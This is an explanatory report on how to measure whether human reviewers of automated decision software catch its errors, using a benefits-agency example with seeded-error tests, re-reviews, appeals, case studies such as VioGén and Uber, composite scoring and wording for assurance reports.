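A caseworker may fail to correct a wrong flag because he would have missed the error even without seeing the software's output, or because automation bias leads him to defer to it. To separate the two causes, the assessor can ask him to decide from the file alone, then show him the output and let him change his decision. She has to include claims that the software didn't flag, because if every claim in the queue is flagged, he knows the output before he opens the file.

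These are invented results for 100 wrong flags:

| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision right | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| First decision wrong | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The caseworkers decided 70 of the 100 claims correctly on their own, but 48 after seeing the flag. Training in how to read payslips might help with the 30 claims they first got wrong, but would do little for the 25 where they gave up a correct answer. The assessor also needs the same table for correct flags, which may correct more decisions than the flags here made wrong.

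The method changes the behaviour it measures. People who have already committed to an answer may defer less than usual, and Green cites studies in which asking for a preliminary decision improved the joint result. Asking for one is therefore a promising permanent safeguard, but the test will probably make review look more effective than it is at an agency whose caseworkers normally see the flag first. Randomly assigning half the cases to the normal procedure would show the size of the difference. The agency must also lower the daily target during the test, or caseworkers will enter any first decision to reach the flag. If the test uses real claims, someone should check every claim that a caseworker switched to a refusal, before the letter goes out.

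### Re-reviews and appeals

In a blind re-review, a second person decides a sample of past cases without seeing the software's output or the first decision. Unlike seeding, the method uses real claims, so it can find errors nobody had thought of. Since overrides are rare, the assessor should sample them separately. She could re-review all of A's 218 overrides and would find that only 55% were right.

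Finding the errors that A missed is much harder. He confirmed 9,782 flags, of which 80 were wrong, so a random sample of 500 would contain only about 4 wrong ones. Finding 4 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 200 for the total number of missed errors, which puts A's detection rate anywhere from 38% to 86%. Seeded errors give a far more precise estimate for the same effort.

The second reviewers will make mistakes too. If they wrongly disagree with 1% of correct confirmations, the sample will contain about 5 false alarms alongside the 4 real errors. Someone has to settle each disagreement with better evidence, for instance by phoning the employer. Second reviewers also can't detect an error that the file doesn't show. If the file contains only the £2,000 total, they will probably confirm the refusal of the cleaner's claim. When a second review finds a wrong refusal, the agency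 has to pay the claimant what she is owed as well as record the result.

Appeals let someone outside the caseworker's office check a decision, often with new evidence, but only for people who appeal. Suppose that 30% of the 80 people whom A wrongly refused appeal, along with 5% of the 9,702 he correctly refused, and that the tribunal always decides correctly. Then 24 of 509 appeals succeed, or about 5%. If the agency starts sending clearer letters and only 1% of correctly refused people appeal, 24 of 121 appeals succeed, or about 20%, even though A's reviews haven't changed.

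An appeal may also succeed because of a document the caseworker never had, so the assessor should read the tribunal's reasons before counting it as the caseworker's error. Appeals come too late to be an agency's main test because, as Green points out, the decision has already done harm by then. The cleaner, for example, may have missed her rent by the time her case appears in the statistics.

### Poland, VioGén, Cigna and Uber

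Most published cases of failed review are based on figures from logs or investigators' findings about procedure, and none of the four below includes a detection rate.

In Poland, software sorted jobseekers into three categories, and advisers were formally free to change the result. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, used statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. It found that staff changed the category in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Other evidence makes it unlikely that this was because the categories were nearly always right. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, describes rules that made it difficult to change someone's category. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that the system should change.

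The low override rate therefore doesn't show that staff were satisfied with the software. But the evaluation counted job centres' opinions, not wrong categories, and a centre could dislike the system while accepting most of its results. According to HIIG, 33% of unemployed people were in the third category, which reduced their chances of getting help, but none of these figures shows how many of them belonged there. AlgorithmWatch reports that the human rights commissioner's main objection before the Constitutional Court was that parliament should have specified the data in law, so that challenge doesn't show how good the reviews were either.

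Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has been violent to his partner will attack her again. Officers can raise the estimate but not lower it. Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's result in 95% of cases. This supports the claim that officers rely heavily on the software, but doesn't show that they were wrong to do so. Eticas also had to conduct its audit without access to the system.

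Figures on deaths don't show whether officers correct wrong ratings. In 2024, the New York Times reported on a review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of whom had been rated at low or negligible risk. Some of these ratings were probably serious errors that an officer could have corrected. But the newspaper also reported that 83% of all active cases had such ratings, compared with 56% of the women who were killed, so the ratings contained some information about risk. A useful test would compare cases in which officers raised the risk rating with similar cases in which they didn't.

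The American health insurer Cigna used software to identify claims that did not match its list of approved tests and treatments, and company doctors signed the denials. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. With that average, doctors could not have read most of the claims individually, though they may have opened some files. One minute on one claim and none on the next 49 would give the same average.

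Cigna disputes the reporting, saying that the process speeds up payment for routine procedures and doesn't deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. Neither point explains how a doctor could assess a claim in 1.2 seconds. Still, the figure is evidence only about the review, and many of the denials may have been correct under the patients' policies.

The Uber case concerns whether anyone reviewed the decisions at all. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026) summarises the Dutch authority's decision. Uber automatically deactivated drivers' accounts, temporarily if it suspected fraud or their customer ratings were too low, and permanently if their ratings stayed low. The authority found breaches of Article 22 of the GDPR and of the duty to inform drivers under Article 13. The case began with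 complaints from 171 French drivers and covers incidents from 2018 to 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French authority that cooperated on the case, refers to "the complete absence of human intervention".

Uber has appealed, and there is no final court decision. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That count excludes other years, deactivations for other reasons, and the fraud suspensions. The fine doesn't measure the scale of the harm either, because the authority calculated it as a fraction of Uber's turnover. The decision supports a finding that nobody reviewed certain deactivations, but it does not show how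 many of them were wrong or whether a reviewer would have noticed the errors. For the disputed permanent deactivations, the most useful evidence would be a log of who did what between the low rating and the account's closure.

### Can people do what the rules ask?

Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide this oversight, and that the policies make flawed software look safe enough to use.

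His evidence for the first flaw begins with automation bias, in which people fail to act because the software gave no warning, or follow its advice despite contradictory evidence. Training and explicit instructions to check the software reduce this bias but don't eliminate it. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations don't reliably help, and in some experiments they increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

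Green also argues that agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. When something goes wrong, managers can blame the reviewer. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

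But reviewers do catch errors in some settings. Green himself mentions a study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) of software that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen reports of child neglect and abuse. A technical fault had made the software show wrong scores for some families, and staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They could also compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

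This suggests that a reviewer's ability to correct wrong decisions depends largely on having information that the software lacks or has misread. Someone who sees only what the software sees has little basis for doubting its prediction. The benefits caseworker is in a better position because he only needs to open two payslips and read the dates, not make a better prediction than the software. Green's mismatch argument is much weaker for tasks like his, though automation bias and the daily target could still stop him from checking the payslips.

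Recent experiments also indicate that the design of the task matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check suggestions from an AI system. Participants who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions, so an agency whose rejection form takes fifteen minutes may be discouraging its reviewers from rejecting errors. In grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues in 2025, participants found some approaches more rewarding, including looking for marks that the software had wrongly awarded, using what they knew of its strengths and weaknesses. The workshops produced ideas for improving reviews but did not measure how often reviewers detected errors.

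Spatola cites a Stanford University analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance when people have a real incentive to check and using the explanations is easier than doing the task unaided. Showing the caseworker two pay dates beside the £2,000 total would probably help more than a page about how the model works.

Green accepts that better design may improve oversight, but says how much it can do so is an open empirical question. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, he would require an agency to publish a written justification showing that the software suits the task and that any proposed oversight works. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject it. The evidence would come from quick, inexpensive experiments with laypeople, followed by experiments with the staff who will do the job. Monitoring would continue after launch because people's use of software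 changes over time.

The benefits agency could run a trial with two comparable sets of claims whose correct answers are known. Caseworkers would decide one set on their own and the other with the software, and the software would also decide both sets alone. If caseworkers wrongly refuse more claims with the software than without it, the agency has no case for adopting it to improve accuracy. The trial has to include the target of 90 flags a day, because caseworkers with a quiet room and unlimited time would do better than they could in the office.

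Agencies could object that the trial delays useful software while claimants live with the existing manual process's mistakes. This is fair where the manual process is bad, but the trial also measures those mistakes, so it would show how much the delay harms claimants. A small agency could share the expense with others that buy the same product, as long as each repeats the part of the trial that depends on its own targets and staff.

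If the caseworkers fail the trial, the agency can halve the target and repeat the trial to see whether lack of time was the problem. If they still miss most of the wrong flags, Green recommends improving the software or no longer using it, rather than adding another reviewer.

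## Combining the evidence into a judgement

A regulator that has scored the benefits agency's documents, surveyed its caseworkers and planted errors in their queue still has to decide whether the agency's oversight is good enough. It could combine the results into a composite indicator, a single number calculated from several others. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written mainly for people who compare countries, notes that a composite is easier to interpret than a long list of indicators but can "disguise serious failings" in some of those indicators.

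### A pass at 0.60

The figures in this assessment are invented. Two coders scored how specifically the agency's documents describe 20 aspects of oversight, each from 0 to 3. The agency got 51 of 60 points, or 0.85. It withheld its documents on two further aspects.

In a questionnaire, the regulator also asked 80 of the agency's 400 caseworkers, chosen at random, whether they have the authority, information and time to reject wrong flags. The 64 who replied gave an average answer of 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Because the lowest possible answer is 1, the score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 is (4.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.80. Dividing by 5 would give 0.84, and an agency whose caseworkers all chose the worst answer would score 0.20 instead of 0.

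Finally, a tester planted 100 wrong flags, each caused by two paydays in one month. Caseworkers rejected 15 of them, a detection rate of 0.15. The plain average of the three scores is

(0.85 + 0.80 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.60

With a pass mark of 0.50, the agency passes comfortably, although its caseworkers confirmed 85 of 100 refusals just like the cleaner's. Even if they had caught none of the 100, the agency would have scored 0.55 and passed.

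Some rescaling methods would make this worse. Min-max rescaling, which the OECD handbook describes, gives the worst performer 0 and the best 1. If the best of forty agencies caught only 30% of seeded errors, it would still score 1 for detection. The regulator should therefore use the detection rate without rescaling it.

### Four ways to use the scores

Averaging works well for several imperfect readings of the same property, such as those from two thermometers in one room. The agency's three scores measure different things, so a high score on one does not correct an error in another.

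The choice of rule matters most when regulators compare agencies. Here are the cleaner's agency and two others:

| | Cleaner's agency | Agency B | Agency C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Staff survey | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Detection | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Plain average | 0.60 (1st) | 0.58 (2nd) | 0.57 (3rd) |
| Weighted average, half on detection | 0.49 (3rd) | 0.59 (2nd) | 0.61 (1st) |
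| Geometric mean | 0.47 (3rd) | 0.58 (1st) | 0.55 (2nd) |
| At least 0.50 on every measure | Fails | Passes | Fails |

A plain average is easy to explain and anyone can check it, but a high score on one measure can fully offset a low score on another. The OECD handbook gives the example of one country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another that scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although living conditions would be very different.

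A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the root, reduces this problem. The first country gets 2.14 and the second still gets 6. It also rewards an agency more for raising a low score than a high one. If the cleaner's agency raises its detection rate by 0.10, its geometric mean rises by 0.09, but the same improvement in its documents adds only 0.02. Under a plain average, both add 0.03, even though rewriting a manual is much cheaper than improving detection.

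But a single zero reduces the whole geometric mean to zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI, avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. With this method, a small agency whose caseworkers caught none of ten seeded errors would still get a total close to zero, although its true detection rate could be as high as 30%.

Weights let the regulator give more influence to the measures it considers more important. The OECD handbook calls all weights value judgements, including equal weights, whichever method produces them. If the regulator weighted the 20 document items, eight survey questions and one detection rate equally, the detection rate would count for about 3% of the total, and the cleaner's agency would score 0.81.

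The agency would fail only if the regulator gave detection more than 48% of the weight and split the rest equally. Even then, agencies could offset a lower score on one measure with a higher score on another. With half the weight on detection and a quarter on documents, a rise of 0.20 in the document score would offset a fall of 0.10 in detection. Weights can also change rankings. In the handbook's main example, an index of technological achievement for 23 countries, South Korea comes second, fourth, fifth or sixth depending on the weighting method.

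A measure's weight also doesn't reliably show how much it influences the overall score. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) proposes a way to measure each variable's influence in a composite indicator. If all forty agencies scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on documents but between 0.10 and 0.70 on detection, detection would largely determine their ranking even with equal weights. The document scores would mainly help every agency reach the pass mark.

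**A minimum for each measure.** Under this rule, an agency has to reach a set level on every measure, so excellent documents cannot make up for reviewers who miss most errors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies a similar rule to audits. It grades an audit's independence in three respects and uses the lowest grade as the overall result, because strength in one respect does not offset weakness in another.

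Minimums have drawbacks too. Suppose an agency is good enough on all three measures, but has a 10% chance of falling below the minimum on each by bad luck. If these chances are independent, the agency will fail 27% of the time. Using the same minimum for every measure can also be too rigid. Agency C catches the most errors of the three agencies but fails because of its documents. The regulator could reasonably require 0.50 for detection but only 0.30 for documents, since a thin manual does much less harm than a missed error.

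The regulator can publish the three scores side by side as a profile, without combining them into a total. This preserves each score and lets the agency see what to fix. The profile can also include figures that do not fit into a total, such as how often caseworkers reject correct flags. However, a regulator with hundreds of profiles still has to decide whom to inspect first, and journalists may calculate their own average.

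The ranking depends on the rule mainly when agencies score high on some measures and low on others. If one agency beats another on all three measures, every rule in the table puts it ahead. da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, applied 13 methods to ten fictitious countries. A country with a high income but environmental scores of zero ranked anywhere from first to last, depending on the method, and one method excluded it. Three countries with balanced scores moved by at most two places. More elaborate methods did not necessarily stop high scores from offsetting low ones. Under one of them, a country with zeros for life expectancy, education and income came fifth because the researchers had not set a veto.

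For human oversight, the best approach is probably to publish each agency's separate scores and set a minimum score for detecting errors, because good documentation doesn't make up for an undetected error that costs someone money. A total score can still help decide which of the agencies above the minimum to visit first.

### Reporting uncertainty

Each of the agency's figures could have come out differently:

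| Source of uncertainty | Figure affected | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The test used only 100 seeded errors | Detection, 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.23 |
| 16 of the 80 caseworkers did not reply | Survey, 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.84 |
| The coders disagreed before discussion | Documents, 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| The agency withheld documents on two aspects | Documents, 0.85 | 0.77 to 0.86 |
| Each measure's weight could be 20% to 60% | Total, 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.70 |

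The detection range is a 95% confidence interval, and would be a little wider if each caseworker got several seeded errors. The survey range runs from the result if all 16 missing caseworkers had chosen only 1s to the result if they had chosen only 5s. Sampling error is smaller, at about 0.05 either way if individual averages have a standard deviation of 0.8. One coder originally gave the documents 48 points and the other gave them 54. This 6-point difference shows how much their disagreement matters for one agency, whereas an agreement statistic describes how consistently they scored all the agencies. The withheld documents could have earned anything from 0 to 6 points, so the score lies between 51/66 and 57/66.

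The regulator should report these ranges separately, because a confidence interval is not a worst case. It should also check which source of uncertainty affects the result most. Moving the detection rate from 0.09 to 0.23 changes the plain average by 0.05, while changing the weights moves the total by 0.28. Testing with more seeded errors would therefore do little to settle whether the agency passes on its total, which depends mainly on the weights the regulator chooses. But the agency fails a detection minimum of 0.50 at every rate in the range, so the report should lead with that result.

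Other agencies will be closer to the threshold. If caseworkers catch 55 of 100 errors, the confidence interval runs from 45% to 64%. Before testing begins, the regulator has to decide whether such an agency passes, fails or takes a second test.

*Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* (2021) suggests replacing the single total with an interval that covers different degrees of compensation. A simple version runs from the lowest score to the plain average, which gives 0.15 to 0.60 for the cleaner's agency and 0.55 to 0.58 for Agency B. A wide interval shows that the average depends on compensation.

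Missing records are hardest to deal with when nobody knows they are missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that checked 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the tool had stopped reading exactly at its size limit. An assessor who receives a log with exactly 10,000 rows should ask whether the export has a limit. For each important record, Ghanem and Al-Bander would state whether the collection finished, which population it came from, and what it excluded and why. Without this information, a log supports conclusions only about the cases it contains.

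### When the evidence conflicts

*AS 1105*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on audit evidence, requires auditors of American listed companies to do further work when two sources are inconsistent. Under the standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. If the agency's caseworkers rate their own reviews highly but miss 85% of seeded errors, surveying the other 320 caseworkers will not resolve the conflict. The next check has to distinguish between the likely causes.

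| Conflict | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Good documents, poor detection | The daily target leaves too little time; the screen omits the pay dates; staff ignore the manual | Repeat the test with half the target for one group and pay dates on screen for another |
| Poor documents, good detection | Experienced staff follow unwritten rules; the seeded errors were too easy; staff recognised the test | Plant harder errors, and test new staff separately |
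| Confident staff, poor detection | Nobody tells staff about errors they missed; they fear criticising their employer | Compare their answers with the logs, then show them the missed cases |
| Satisfied recipients, inaccurate explanations | The letters are fluent and polite; recipients cannot see how the software works | Rerun the software for a random sample of letters, and correct any that are wrong |
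| Accurate explanations, dissatisfied recipients | People object to the refusal itself; the key figure is hard to find | Separate approved from refused claimants, and test whether they can find the figure |
| Good detection, very many overrides | The software is often wrong; staff reject too many correct flags | Re-review a random sample of overrides blind |
| Good detection, many successful appeals | The test left out common errors; claimants supply new evidence on appeal | Read the appeal decisions and plant the errors they reveal |

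The first conflict is the one at the cleaner's agency. If detection rises to 0.70 when the pay dates appear on screen but stays at 0.15 when the target is halved, the agency should change the screen first. If neither change helps, the assessor can watch caseworkers at work, although they may be more careful when watched.

An agency with good detection should not fail because its documentation is poor. It does need to write down what its best caseworkers do, because their knowledge will otherwise be lost when they leave.

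According to the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm has a deficient design and should not go into production until the risks are under control. So if caseworkers correctly reject 40% of a system's flags, their overrides are evidence of good oversight but also of a fault in the software, which the agency should repair.

### How much evidence is enough

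The amount of evidence required should depend first on how much harm a wrong decision can do. The EDPS recommends more formal and robust oversight for high-risk systems and accepts lighter arrangements for others. A small landlord who uses software to choose whom to evict needs more evidence than a large library that uses software to recommend books.

Suppose a small council has three caseworkers who review 30 flags a week, with moderate consequences for claimants. It needs a page that states who may reject a flag and how, and a list of rejected flags with reasons. Every three months, someone who does not review flags should compare ten letters with the case files and plant ten errors. A neighbouring council could supply this person in exchange for the same service.

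A staff survey would be pointless, because three people cannot answer anonymously. A score would not help much either, since the caseworkers can instead discuss the errors they missed. After a year, the council will have 40 results. If its caseworkers caught 30 of the errors, their detection rate is probably between 60% and 86%.

A regulator surveying, say, 300 agencies can collect documents from all of them, along with a short questionnaire that asks for counts, such as how many flags caseworkers rejected last month. It should then run seeded-error tests at 30 agencies chosen at random, and at any others whose answers look suspicious. At five minutes per flag, reviewing 50 seeded errors takes about four hours of an agency's time.

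The regulator has to report results for the random and suspicious agencies separately. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors may not project results from items they picked for a particular reason to everything else, and the same logic applies to agencies picked because they looked suspicious. If 12 of the 30 random agencies fall below the detection minimum, the regulator can estimate that between 25% and 58% of all agencies would do so, or roughly 75 to 175 of them.

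The random tests also show whether document scores predict detection. If the scores do not, the regulator can still publish them, but under the heading "quality of documentation".

**An auditor of one high-stakes system** needs direct evidence on both explanations and review. A reasonable minimum is about 100 seeded errors of each serious type, a set of correct flags to measure false changes, and software reruns for 60 randomly chosen letters. The auditor should add six months of logs, blind re-reviews of overrides and the reasons for successful appeals. Interviews and surveys help explain the results but cannot replace any of these tests. The EDPS recommends re-evaluating oversight whenever the system changes, so a major update should trigger new tests.

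The auditor's own tools also need attention. Suppose the agency uses a language model to check its letters, and the auditor uses one to look for remaining errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for how often both will miss the same error. If each misses a share p of errors, it is

Pr(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 20%, both miss only 4% when their misses are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible if both use the same model, the figure is 12%. At a correlation of 1, it is 20%, and the auditor's check adds nothing. A person should therefore repeat the most important checks without the model.

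### What an assessor may write

Professional assurance reports already use different wording depending on the amount of evidence. The FRC, Britain's audit regulator, has separate requirements for reasonable and limited assurance. *What can non-audit assurance do for your business?*, a page by the accountancy firm AAB, gives the typical phrases. Reasonable assurance rests on detailed testing and uses a positive conclusion, such as "In our opinion…". Limited assurance involves less work and uses a negative one, such as "Nothing has come to our attention…".

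The negative phrase is easy to abuse, because an assessor who has hardly looked can also use it truthfully. An assessor who uses it should list the checks they made. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), on audits of leading AI companies, similarly says that assurance levels should help readers understand which assumptions remain untested.

For algorithmic decision systems, the wording can follow the evidence closely:

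| Evidence | The assessor may write | The assessor may not write |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | "The agency's procedure allows caseworkers to reject any flag." | "Caseworkers can reject any flag." |
| Staff survey | "Caseworkers who replied rated their authority, information and time at 4.2 out of 5." | "Caseworkers have what they need to review flags." |
| Claimant survey | "62% of refused claimants who replied said that they understood the letter." | "62% of refused claimants understand why the agency refused them." |
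| Logs | "In March, caseworkers opened the payslips for 30% of flags." | "In March, caseworkers checked the income figure for 30% of flags." |
| Software reruns | "In all 60 sampled letters, the stated factors affected the score as described." | "The agency's explanations are always accurate." |
| Seeded errors | "Caseworkers caught 15 of 100 seeded double-payday errors." | "Caseworkers catch 15% of wrong refusals." |
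| Several direct tests over six months, with consistent results | "In our opinion, review corrected most errors of the types we tested between January and June." | "The system is safe", or "Human oversight is effective" without a period or a list of error types |

A signature on a review is one of the weaker forms of evidence. The Center for Audit Quality, an American body that represents auditing firms, warns auditors that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review works. If the log shows only that a caseworker clicked "confirm", the assessor can report that the caseworker confirmed the flag, but not that the caseworker reviewed it.

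An assessor can state that an agency met 18 of 20 criteria derived from Article 14 of the AI Act, but should leave it to a regulator or court to decide whether the agency complied with the article.

The assessor cannot write that nothing has come to her attention about the cleaner's agency, because the seeded-error test found a serious problem. She could write: "The agency's written procedures are detailed, and most caseworkers who replied were confident in their reviews. However, caseworkers confirmed 85 of 100 seeded refusals that counted two paydays as one month's income. The agency does not meet the minimum for error detection."
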